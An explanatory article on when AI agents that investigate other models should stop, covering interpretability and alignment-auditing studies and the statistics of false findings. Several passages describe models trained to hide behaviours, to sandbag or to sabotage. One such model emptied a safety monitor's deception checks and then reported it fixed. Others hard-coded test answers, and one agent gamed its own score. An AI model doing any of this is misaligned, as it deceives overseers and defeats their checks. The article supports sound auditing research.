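# When an AI agent investigating another model should stop and report

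## What an investigating agent does and what its report claims

An investigating agent is an AI system that designs and runs experiments on another AI model (the target model), then writes a report of what it concludes. Researchers use such agents in interpretability and alignment auditing. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, the agent tries to explain what some component of the target does. In alignment auditing, it searches for hidden or unintended behaviour, such as a goal that the target has learned to keep from its users. There is always another experiment to run in either kind of investigation, so somebody has to choose a stopping rule, which is the condition under which the investigation ends and the agent writes its report.

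*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reproduces parts of one investigation. The agent studied how GPT-2-small, an old and much-studied language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". It had to explain attention head 9 in layer 9. An attention head carries information from earlier words to the current position, and its attention weights measure how much it draws on each earlier word.

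The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, began with existing measurements from ten sentences. The head put most of its attention at the final "to" on the person who was not giving anything, with a weight of 0.81 on Joseph when Gregory was the giver and 0.87 on Ryan when Kenneth was. The agent drew up five hypotheses from this: the head might pick out the recipient of a gift, pick out whoever is not acting regardless of the verb, pick out the first-named person in an "X and Y" pair, follow a crude rule about word position, or mix grammar with meaning. To distinguish between these, the agent changed "gave" to "talked" and "listened", swapped the order of the names, added a third person, and replaced the head's output with its output on a different sentence to see whether the prediction changed.

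Its final report described a "human recipient identification" mechanism. The head attends to the human name that is not the current actor, typically with a weight of 0.7 to 0.95. It does this after many action verbs, but not for companies or celestial bodies. Knocking out the head's contribution lowers the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16.

The core of the report agrees with the published human analysis, which calls this component a "name mover" head, meaning that it attends to the recipient's name and copies it forward. But the agent also restricted the mechanism to humans in social situations and added that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". In the round that Haklay and colleagues print, the agent tested other verbs with three new sentences and name order with two. A few more sentences might have overturned the restriction to humans, or fifty more might have confirmed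 it and wasted the effort. The agent stopped because its instructions let it stop once it thought its hypothesis "is proved". Across the study, investigating one component took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent worked it out from its experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about this circuit without any experiments, it recited the published findings, including head 9.9. They then mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. So the agent did use its evidence, but it could still reach the published answer when most of that evidence was scrambled, perhaps because it remembered the answer or because enough of the pattern remained.

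### The loop and its tools

An investigating agent works in a cycle. It observes something, proposes hypotheses that would explain it, runs an experiment that can distinguish between them, and revises them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives an example involving features in Google's Gemma-2 models. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that ideally stands for one concept. A one-pass labelling method had labelled one feature, from the texts that activated it most, as expressions of "knowledge and understanding" about technology. For each hypothesis, the agent wrote 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. After revision, every top-ranked hypothesis mentioned that the texts were in informal French, which the first label had missed.

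The usual tools are few:

- **Prompting:** the agent sends the target messages and reads the replies.
- **Reading activations:** the agent records the numbers that the target's components compute as it processes a text.
- **Sparse autoencoder features:** a separately trained network splits those activations into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once, which makes them easier to label.
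- **Activation patching:** the agent takes an activation from one run, inserts it into another, and measures the change in output.
- **Steering:** the agent adds a chosen direction to the activations while the target runs and watches how its answers shift.

Patching and steering intervene on the target's internals, whereas reading activations only shows correlations, so the methods support different claims in a report. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which set agents 20 tasks of finding a feature for a given concept, frontier models found features that responded selectively, but they scored only 31.47 on steering, against 57.75 for a baseline curated by experts. An agent can therefore have good evidence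 that a feature is active on Portuguese text but hardly any that it makes the model write Portuguese.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an early agent that ran the whole cycle, built on GPT-4V to study vision models. MAIA often started by fetching the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly. It then generated or edited images to test an idea, such as whether a neuron that responded to a bow tie on a pet would also respond to one on a child. Human judges preferred MAIA's labels to those of human experts in 53% of comparisons on artificial neurons whose function the researchers knew. MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples.

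Small samples were also a problem for earlier agents. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) reports that MAIA's predecessors at MIT failed to accurately describe almost half of the functions in a test set. Rott Shaham attributed much of this to insufficient sampling where a function was noisy or irregular. In Gordon's example, a neuron responds to ground transportation and an agent reports "road transportation". This description is nearly right, but the agent would have to try a prompt about trains to find that it is too narrow.

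Since then researchers have extended the approach to language models and to audits of whole models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's interface, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts.

### Positive and negative reports

The report on head 9.9 is a positive report, meaning it states that a mechanism exists. An audit that finds a hidden goal also produces a positive report. A negative report states that a search found no problem. The two kinds of report go wrong in different ways and need different evidence.

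A positive report is a false alarm when what it describes is absent, or present only some of the time. Human researchers had labelled one head in another small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in 42% of them. In auditing, the danger is that an investigator mistakes suggestive internals for proof of wrongdoing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, re-examined its target models with sparse autoencoders and found features whose labels could be taken as weak evidence that a model was knowingly making errors. The researchers remained divided over whether such features would have helped the auditors.

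One positive report can also contain many claims. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent suspected from a target's internals that the target recommended bottled water too often, checked, and wrote "BINGO!". Anthropic also released the final report of one successful run, which lists more than 139 behaviours under one root cause. The list starts with bottled water and goes on to include chocolate in savoury recipes and voting reminders in conversations about sewing. Much of the list could be wrong even if the root cause is right.

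A negative report is wrong when the agent has missed something. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Their agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat tools and in 58.0% with the best tool they tried. These figures are generous, since the agent could submit ten guesses and a run counted as a success if any was right. They also provide almost no information about false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour and a run could succeed with nine wrong guesses.

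An agent's tools affect which behaviors it misses. With chat tools alone, the AuditBench agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. With either set-up, the agent could have reported no problem when there was one, and the behavior it was more likely to miss differed. Rott Shaham and colleagues likewise warn that when their agent, MAIA, finds no evidence of a problem, this does not show that the problem is absent.

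Seeing both errors at once requires some targets with a problem and some without. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models to judge blind. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work openly, and two were benign. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a written summary. The summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent's transcripts also contained evidence against the other two, but averaging hid it because even the benign models misbehaved in scattered ways. The auditor read the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

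One benign model had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The auditor looked for similar reports, could not substantiate any other clear sabotage, and kept the estimated probability of sabotage below 50%. Stopping at that one transcript could have led to a false alarm. The auditor would also have missed two cases of sabotage by stopping at the agent's summary.

### Putting numbers on the two errors

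A small example can introduce the standard statistical terms for these risks. Suppose an agent believes that a feature responds to informal French. It writes 12 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt in informal French and one matched control, and predicts that the informal French prompt will activate the feature more. The prediction holds in 9 of the 12 pairs.

The null hypothesis is the uninteresting possibility that a finding has to rule out. Here it is that the explanation is worthless and picks the right prompt half the time, like a coin. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Twelve coin tosses can fall in 4,096 equally likely ways, of which 220 give nine heads, 66 give ten, 12 give eleven and one gives twelve:

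$$P(X \ge 9) = \frac{220 + 66 + 12 + 1}{4096} = \frac{299}{4096} \approx 0.073$$

A worthless explanation would do this well about once in 14 tries. (This is not the probability that the explanation is worthless. That would also depend on how plausible the explanation was to begin with.)

An agent that reports a finding whenever it gets 9 or more successes out of 12 therefore has a 7.3% probability of reporting a finding when the null hypothesis is true. This probability is called the false positive rate, and researchers usually cap it at a level called alpha, often 0.05. To stay under 0.05 with 12 pairs, the agent has to require at least 10 successes, which lowers the rate to 1.9%.

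The stricter bar makes the agent miss more real findings. If the French explanation is good enough to be right in 80% of pairs, the agent will reach 10 out of 12 only 56% of the time. This probability of reporting a finding when it is real is called power. With 24 pairs and a bar of 17, power rises to 91% and the false positive rate is 3.2%. Lowering one error rate raises the other when the amount of data is fixed, but planning in advance to collect more data can keep both low.

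The false positive rate helps a reader judge a positive report, and statistical power helps them judge a negative one. The 35.5% from AuditBench is the measured power averaged over 14 behaviours, which is low.

### What a stopping rule has to decide

A stopping rule combines three decisions that are easily confused: whether the evidence is sufficient for the claim, whether more experiments are worth running, and whether the agent or someone else decides when to stop.

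Sufficiency is harder to judge than it looks, as the French example shows. At 9 out of 12, the agent is just short of the usual threshold. If it tries one more pair and succeeds, the same calculation gives 0.046 for 10 out of 13, and it can report a finding. But that calculation assumes the number of pairs was fixed at 13 beforehand. This agent ran a thirteenth pair because it was short after twelve, and it would presumably have run a fourteenth if it had still been short.

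Marin-Llobet and Ferrando let their agent revise each explanation up to four times. With the stronger language models, a revised explanation beat the original for roughly 80% of features, and most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds. For some features, further revision did not single out one explanation. For example, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" still scored about equally well as explanations of one feature after all the revisions. It can be sensible to end such an investigation without enough evidence for any single explanation, provided that the report leaves the question open. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent does this by flagging the feature as having several meanings.

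Investigations also differ in who decides when to stop. The agent that studied head 9.9 judged its own hypothesis, which is convenient but risky because Anthropic found that its investigator tended to fixate on early ideas. In *Mechanist* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents, a separate verification agent judges whether the results are reliable enough to end the run. AuditBench set a limit beforehand of 25,000 tokens of the agent's own writing. In the saboteur audit, a human with a two-hour limit made the decision.

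## How current agents decide to stop, and how often they are wrong

Most investigating agents stop when they declare themselves finished, their answer stops changing, their answer passes their own test, or a budget runs out. Several systems combine two of these conditions. Any of the conditions can be met while the answer is wrong, though this happens differently for each.

### The agent declares itself finished

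The agent that studied head 9.9 stops the first time it writes a final hypothesis without calling a tool. Haklay and colleagues' instructions require it to use activation patching, try its own prompts as well as the supplied ones, and settle on one hypothesis that covers most of the prompts. But they don't specify a minimum number of prompts, an effect size or a test that the hypothesis must pass, so in practice the language model's own judgment determines when the run ends.

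The agent declared itself finished in every run, but its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those from a simpler method. In that method, Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model a fixed batch of experimental results and had it explain each component in one pass, with no chance to run further experiments. The agent's results also varied a lot between runs. One measure scores how similarly the attention heads in a group behave, with random groups scoring below zero. For a circuit that completes acronyms, groups based on the agent's explanations averaged −0.02 and the best scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published grouping. Some of this spread comes from the grouping, which is a separate step.

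*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses a similar rule. Its agent judges whether a customer's fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) has made a model harmful. It stops when it thinks it has enough evidence to give a risk score from 0 to 10. Although the agent is told to investigate thoroughly with all available tools, audits lasted only around 20 turns, and Egler and colleagues suggest that encouraging it to continue might improve its results.

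HYVE, an agent that explains components of small language models, writes a hypothesis for each component, then a plan that states which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it, and then the code for the test. It moves on to the next component as soon as it judges that one test result supports the hypothesis. Otherwise, it writes a new hypothesis, taking the refuted one into account.

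In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) ran HYVE on 163 components whose roles they knew, because the networks had been built to carry out known programs. The agent chose the correct label from five possible roles for 79% of components with the best language model and 67% with the worst. Its written descriptions scored lower, averaging between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stronger models, the initial hypotheses usually fitted the observations. More of the failures came from the validation step: incomplete test plans, code that crashed, and hypotheses that the agent never resolved. This is a problem for a rule that uses the agent's own test to decide when to move on.

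### The answer stops changing

InterpAgent, the system of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando that corrected the label on the informal French feature, has a more explicit rule. It scores each candidate explanation on seven measures, ranks the candidates on each measure, and averages the seven ranks. It declares convergence when three conditions hold together:

- The top-ranked explanation has stayed the same over consecutive rounds.
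- The average rank has improved by less than 0.5.
- Newly written control prompts, which should leave the feature inactive, have revealed no further counterexamples.

If this doesn't happen, the agent stops after a fixed number of rounds, for instance five.

The 0.5 threshold is fairly permissive. It amounts to 3.5 places in total across the seven measures, so an explanation can still be gaining a place on three of them when the agent stops. Ranks are also relative, so one candidate will come top even if all of them are poor. Most of the candidates come from the same language model, so a stable winner may only mean that the model is no longer generating better ones.

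The search for counterexamples is a useful safeguard against this, but it is small. One of its two measures uses five texts that activate the feature and five that do not. An explanation that wrongly covers one in five of the texts that leave the feature inactive would still get all five of those texts right about a third of the time, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The agent also writes the controls itself, so it is unlikely to test a case it overlooked when forming the explanation, such as trains in the road transport example. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that language models write less informative tests for abstract or context-dependent features, and that more rounds do not guarantee steady improvement.

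### The agent tests its own conclusion

SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, looks for attributes, such as the background, that influence a vision model's recognition of an object. Once it has a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for 20 new images. If the conclusion is right, ten of the images should get high scores from the vision model and ten should get low scores. An image generator makes the images, and the vision model scores them. SAIA stops if the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart. The researchers set the required gap by experiment.

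In one run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector favoured educational settings. But the highest-scoring test images showed a child playing directly with the bear, so the agent refined its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds. SAIA has to stop at ten rounds, when it returns the explanation that fitted best.

This is better evidence than conviction or stability, because the conclusion was used to make predictions about new images that could have failed. But it doesn't show that the conclusion is complete. The researchers built ten target models that each depended on two attributes. Five responded fully only when both were present (one bench detector, for example, needed a wooden bench on a beach), and SAIA found both attributes in four of these. The other five responded fully to either attribute alone, and SAIA found both in only one. The researchers think this is probably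 because the agent stops once it has found one attribute. This could happen because an agent that has concluded "wooden benches" compares wooden benches with other benches. Unless many of the others happen to be on beaches, the wooden benches get a higher average response and the conclusion passes the test.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, set several pass marks at once. Their agent, DAFI, explains sparse autoencoder features by what activates them and by what they do to the model's output. It stops when an explanation meets all of these criteria, or after ten rounds:

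- At least 80% of the prompts that should activate the feature do so.
- At least 80% of closely related prompts that should not activate it leave it inactive.
- The description of the words that the feature promotes scores at least 0.5, where the maximum is 1.
- A language-model judge gives at least 4 out of 5 to the account of how the feature's inputs and outputs are connected.

The first two criteria use measured activations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that wrote the explanations, judges the other two. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the same evidence, it agreed with 87.1% of DeepSeek's pass-or-fail decisions about promoted words and 80.4% of those about the connection. Two researchers who rated 40 features agreed with DeepSeek more often, on 95.0% and 92.5% of them.

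An agent that can score its own work can also keep trying to raise the score when it should stop. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could score its explanations of features as it worked. In one run it rephrased an explanation 45 times in a row to gain 2%, without investigating further. In several other runs it reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it, and finished with a worse one.

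Each explanation is scored by how well a language model can use it to predict which texts or words activate the feature. This method favours simple explanations. For one feature, "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% at predicting texts, while a human expert's fuller explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. An agent that stops at the highest score would keep the less complete explanation.

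*Mechanist* has a separate agent decide whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment, based on the verification agent's feedback and an independent review by GPT-5.4. This should help when an investigator sticks to its first idea. But language models still make the decision, and the disagreement over DAFI's explanations shows that two of them can interpret the same evidence differently.

### A budget runs out

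Sheshadri and colleagues keep prompting the AuditBench agent to continue until it reaches its limit of 25,000 tokens, and only then ask for its ten guesses. This has a statistical advantage, because the agent cannot stop early when a result looks good or carry on because it is one result short. But reaching 25,000 tokens does not show whether the evidence is sufficient.

The size of the budget can greatly affect an agent's results. Liu and colleagues also had Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, explain 25 features with and without a budget restriction. Removing the restriction increased its use from 3.1 million to 13.3 million tokens per feature and raised its score for describing promoted words from 35.0% to 54.8%. DAFI scored 66.7% on a larger set of features with less than 0.8 million tokens each, so a budget that is ample for one agent can be far too small for another.

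Budgets also back up the other stopping rules, as with the ten-round limits in SAIA and DAFI. In those systems, a final explanation may have passed the test or may just be the best one available when the limit was reached, and the report should make clear which it is.

### How often explanations fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed explanations of the first 50 features in one layer of a Gemma-2 model. The explanations came from Delphi, a widely used tool that shows a language model texts that activate a feature and prompts it to describe the feature. No agent was involved, so the review gives a baseline for agents to improve on. Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted each explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, hold up in edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

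By these standards, 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) failed. Only two were factually wrong, including one that described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responded to tokens ending in "u". Seven had the wrong breadth, and three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word description of a pattern that the reviewers could describe in 14 words. The remaining seven described the inputs of features whose main role seemed to be predicting the next word. These standards are demanding, but a mistake about breadth or about what a feature does could still mislead someone who relies on the label to monitor or steer a model.

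The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built to fix these problems did no better than Delphi on the usual scores, averaging 81.6% on 27 features against Delphi's 83.8%. It sometimes gave clearly better explanations where Delphi had failed, such as recognising that a feature responded to words about television and not to the word "on". It also had a steering tool that could reveal features related to output, but it rarely used the tool because this didn't raise its score.

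Human experts averaged only 67.6%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne considered the experts' explanations better by the five criteria. This makes it hard to trust the scores as a measure of how often any of the three is right.

### How often audits miss a planted behaviour

AuditBench measures misses on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. The success rate with ordinary chat tools was the 35.5% mentioned above, though their earlier summary, from March 2026, put it at about 37%. Three tools raised that rate above 50%. All three have a second language model write a varied set of prompts instead of leaving that to the agent.

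The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. They planted some behaviours by training on documents that described them and others by training on example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest targets, which were trained with documents and the milder method, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained with conversations and the stronger method. A detection rate measured on one kind of target may therefore not hold for another, and nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

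The agent often missed a behaviour even when it had the evidence. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its transcripts described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another target cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. More tokens might not have helped in such cases, because the agent already had the clue and drew the wrong conclusion.

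Some tools misled the agents. One steered the target model towards honesty, which often produced false confessions of misalignment. Agents spent their budget on these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

In a real audit, the agent could have reported some of those leads as findings. The benchmark's scoring would not penalise this. If every run submits ten distinct guesses and at most one can match the planted behaviour, a success rate of 35.5% means that fewer than 4% of guesses match. The rest are not necessarily all false, because the targets may have other quirks inherited from the original model, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove. But a user who received such a list would not know how much of it to believe.

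### How the sabotage audit lost its evidence

Unlike AuditBench, the sabotage audit by Treutlein and colleagues included clean models, which had no planted problem. All five targets were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. The researchers trained two of the three saboteurs on examples of mostly subtle sabotage and one on extreme examples, but trained none of them to evade an audit. Petri, the automated auditing agent, produced its roughly 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions.

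Some transcripts were damning. In one, a user asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the functions that detected deception and self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed. In another, a model correctly refused to carry out an unauthorised deployment, but in its reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

The agent's overall results exposed only the extreme saboteur. For the other two, its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but its overall summary left out the incriminating cases and averaging diluted the scores.

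This dilution can be strong. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10. Ten contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while the other 990 score 2 for minor misbehaviour. The average is 2.08. A benign model that is slightly more erratic but never commits sabotage would have the same average.

According to Treutlein and colleagues, the automated agent would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the two benign models also misbehaved much more than the production version, so a threshold based on that version could have flagged them too.

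The human auditor, Sam Bowman, found scores for bizarre behaviour especially useful in choosing which transcripts to read, and put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs. Reading the transcripts with the most extreme scores works when a few of them are conclusive. It would be much less useful against a model whose sabotage always looked like an honest mistake. An auditor might have to compare that model's average performance over many tasks instead.

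Classifying all five models correctly is encouraging, but the test is small. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right once in 32 tries. Luck is very unlikely to explain the correct verdicts on the three saboteurs, since the auditor found explicit sabotage by each. The evidence that this method avoids false alarms is much weaker, because it comes from one auditor and two benign models.

### How often audits accuse a clean model

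Egler and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on false alarms. They had eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones, and audited each 20 times with each set of tools. An audit counts as an alarm if its risk score reaches a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more harmful models, so the researchers report detection at several false positive rates:

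| Set-up | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, all tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| One agent, two tools | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Ten audits combined, same two tools | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The two tools let the agent read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. In the combined set-up, another agent reads the reports of ten separate audits, optionally investigates further, and gives the final score.

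The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false positive. Each set of tools was used in 100 audits of benign models, so a false positive rate of 1% is a single audit. Raising the threshold enough to exclude that audit reduces detection from about 90 of the 160 harmful audits to about 10. Even if the 100 benign audits were independent, one false positive would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. They are not quite independent, because they involve only five benign models, and a sixth could behave quite differently.

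Combining ten audits helped most when no false positives were allowed, raising detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with the same two tools. A single agent can fixate on a few examples, and scores for the same model varied between audits, so reviewing ten reports together can correct some of the errors. This requires at least ten times as many audits.

Both this study and AuditBench used investigators that are weak by current standards, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models would probably detect more, but their effect on false alarms is harder to predict, because better-equipped agents also found more to worry about in benign models. When Egler and colleagues added an automatic summary of the training data to a set of three tools, detection at zero false positives fell from 45.3% to 0%, because some benign audits then scored as high as the worst harmful ones.

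Some of these alarms had a basis. A model fine-tuned on a language with little training data sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Whether flagging this model was a false alarm depends on what the audit is meant to find.

A better test for false alarms includes benign models that look suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* included three benign models with odd habits. One of them, Baobab, overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, as did one of the models that underperformed on purpose. An auditor who treated those habits as evidence of sandbagging would wrongly accuse Baobab.

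But three such models, five from Egler and colleagues, and two from the sabotage audit make only ten clean models across the three studies. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can get a benign model to abandon its safeguards. An agent that keeps searching until it finds something alarming may therefore succeed even when the model has no planted problem.

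## How repeated checking and selection produce false findings

An agent has a 5% false positive rate only if it tests one hypothesis once, on an amount of data it chose beforehand, and reports the result either way. Investigating agents rarely work like this. They test again as more data come in, and they try several hypotheses and keep the one that does best. They, or the people running them, may also repeat an investigation and report only the most impressive run. Each habit makes false findings more likely even if every calculation is correct, and together they can raise the risk from 5% to about 90%.

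### Testing again as the data grow

The agent that studied the informal French feature had 9 successes in 12 pairs of prompts, just short of the usual threshold. Suppose it now adds one pair at a time and tests after each, starting at 12 pairs and giving up at 24. It uses the correct threshold for each number of pairs, from 10 out of 12 to 17 out of 24. Each threshold has a false positive rate below 5% on its own, but a worthless explanation now has 13 chances to pass.

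A false explanation passes at the first check, after 12 pairs, in 1.9% of cases. In another 2.7%, it has 9 successes after 12 pairs and gets its tenth on the thirteenth. First passes at 16, 18, 21 or 23 pairs add 4.0%, for a total of 8.6%. If the agent waited for all 24 pairs and tested once, the false positive rate would be 3.2%. Repeated checking raises the rate because the agent stops as soon as an explanation passes, even though that explanation might have fallen below the bar again by 24 pairs.

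Statisticians worked out the general case for clinical trials, where doctors wanted to check the results as patients came in. Suppose the data arrive in equal batches, and each batch gives a score $Z^*$ that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In the notation of *Interim Analysis*, a paper on monitoring such trials, the score for all the data after $k$ batches is

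$$Z(k) = \frac{Z^*(1) + \dots + Z^*(k)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ keeps the standard deviation at 1. At any single look, then, $Z(k)$ has a 5% chance of lying above 1.96 or below −1.96, which is the usual line for significance. The chance of crossing the line at some point is higher:

1. At the first look, 5% of investigations cross the line and stop with a false finding.
2. The other 95% collect a second batch. If the second test used only the new batch, 5% of these would cross as well, for a total of 9.75%. But half of the data in the second test come from the first batch, so an investigation that was far from the line tends to stay far from it. About 3.3% of all investigations cross for the first time here, and the total is 8.3%.
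3. Each later look adds some more first crossings and removes none. The additions get smaller because each new batch is a smaller part of the data.

To get exact figures, one takes the investigations that have not yet crossed, works out how a new batch would move their scores, removes those that cross, and repeats. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) did this in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. One of their questions was whether the problem becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. It doesn't:

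| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Probability of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

Yes-or-no outcomes give lower false-positive rates because tests on a few pairs are stricter than their nominal level. After five pairs, even a perfect score has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. If an investigator tests after every pair, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* puts the false-positive rate at 5.5% after 10 pairs, 10.7% after 20 and 22.7% after 100.

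If an agent keeps testing its data indefinitely as more comes in, the probability of a false finding tends to 1. Suppose the agent tests once, then waits until it has 100 times as much data before testing again. The old data are only 1% of the new total, so the second test carries a nearly independent 5% chance of a false finding. An agent that never stops will have infinitely many of these chances, and eventually one will produce a false finding.

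The law of the iterated logarithm makes this precise. If $S_n$ is the sum of $n$ independent observations from one distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then with probability 1

$$\limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{S_n}{\sqrt{2n \ln \ln n}} = 1$$

In other words, the sum keeps returning to heights of about $\sqrt{2n \ln \ln n}$, while the line for a 5% test is at $1.96\sqrt{n}$. Since $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$ grows without limit, it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold, including 1.96. But it grows very slowly, passing 1.96 at around 920 observations and 3 only at around $10^{39}$. A stricter fixed threshold can therefore protect quite well against false findings in an investigation of limited length, but no fixed threshold is enough if the investigation might go on forever.

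In 1974 McPherson published a table of such stricter thresholds for doctors. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) gives the example of ten looks, where requiring a p-value below 1.07% each time brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. McPherson also wanted researchers to set the number and timing of looks in advance. This is difficult for an agent that decides what to do next from its latest result, because it doesn't know whether it will look ten times or forty.

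### Trying many hypotheses

An agent can also keep the data fixed and vary the hypothesis. If it tests $m$ independent hypotheses at the 5% level and all are false, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^m$. That is 23% for five hypotheses and 64% for twenty.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent ran all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons and reported the strongest, which was that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month (p = 0.019). This might be true, but a dataset of ten unrelated variables would have 45 pairs, and the chance of at least one p-value of 0.019 or lower would be about 58%, treating the pairs as independent. A careful reader could discount the result because the agent mentioned that it had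 compared everything, which the p-value alone does not show.

The problem is larger inside a language model, which can have thousands of features in each layer. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent searches for features that respond to, say, a particular language, it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false findings among the features it selects. Even so, one search returned 3,394 candidate features for Semitic languages, and a language-model judge kept six of them.

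By default, InterpAgent sorts prompts into clusters with similar activations, then tests which activations differ between the clusters. Because it formed the clusters from those same activations, it would find differences even in random noise. The correction can't fix this, so a fair test would need new prompts.

### Five explanations in competition

To explain a feature, InterpAgent writes a one-shot explanation, then up to four refined ones, and ranks them all. It does not correct for choosing among several explanations. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando count how often a refined explanation ranks first.

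If all five were equally good and chance decided the ranking, each would come first 20% of the time. One of the four refined explanations would therefore win 80% of the time without any improvement. (This calculation is the present author's own and does not appear in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's paper.) The published win rates are close to this figure or below it:

| Language model | Features | A refined explanation came first | Expected if all five were equally good |
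|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% | 80% |

Claude's 83.3% is 50 of 60 features, only two more than expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot explanation won 36.6% of the time, considerably more than an equal share.

The results by round also don't show the early improvement that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe. Claude's first revision won for 16.7% of features, the same as the original, and its later revisions won for 21.7% to 23.3%. GPT-4o mini's first revision won for only 6% of features in one layer and 9% in the other, which suggests it was often worse than the original. Only Gemini's first revision came out slightly ahead, at 24.5% and 27%.

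Refinement may still be useful. The 80% figure applies if the five explanations are separate attempts, but revisions of the same idea may be so similar that their scores rise and fall together. If the four revisions were identical, they would count as one competitor, and the chance figure would be 50%. A win rate of 79% would then be good evidence for refinement.

The French feature suggests that the scores are too noisy for this to be a complete defence. Its four revisions meant nearly the same thing, but they scored 2.24, 2.53, −0.72 and 1.39 on one of the seven measures. That measure is the difference in activation, in standard deviations, between the prompts that should activate the feature and those that should not. So an explanation could rank first or fourth because of the prompts that the agent happened to write for it. Still, all four revisions corrected the original label.

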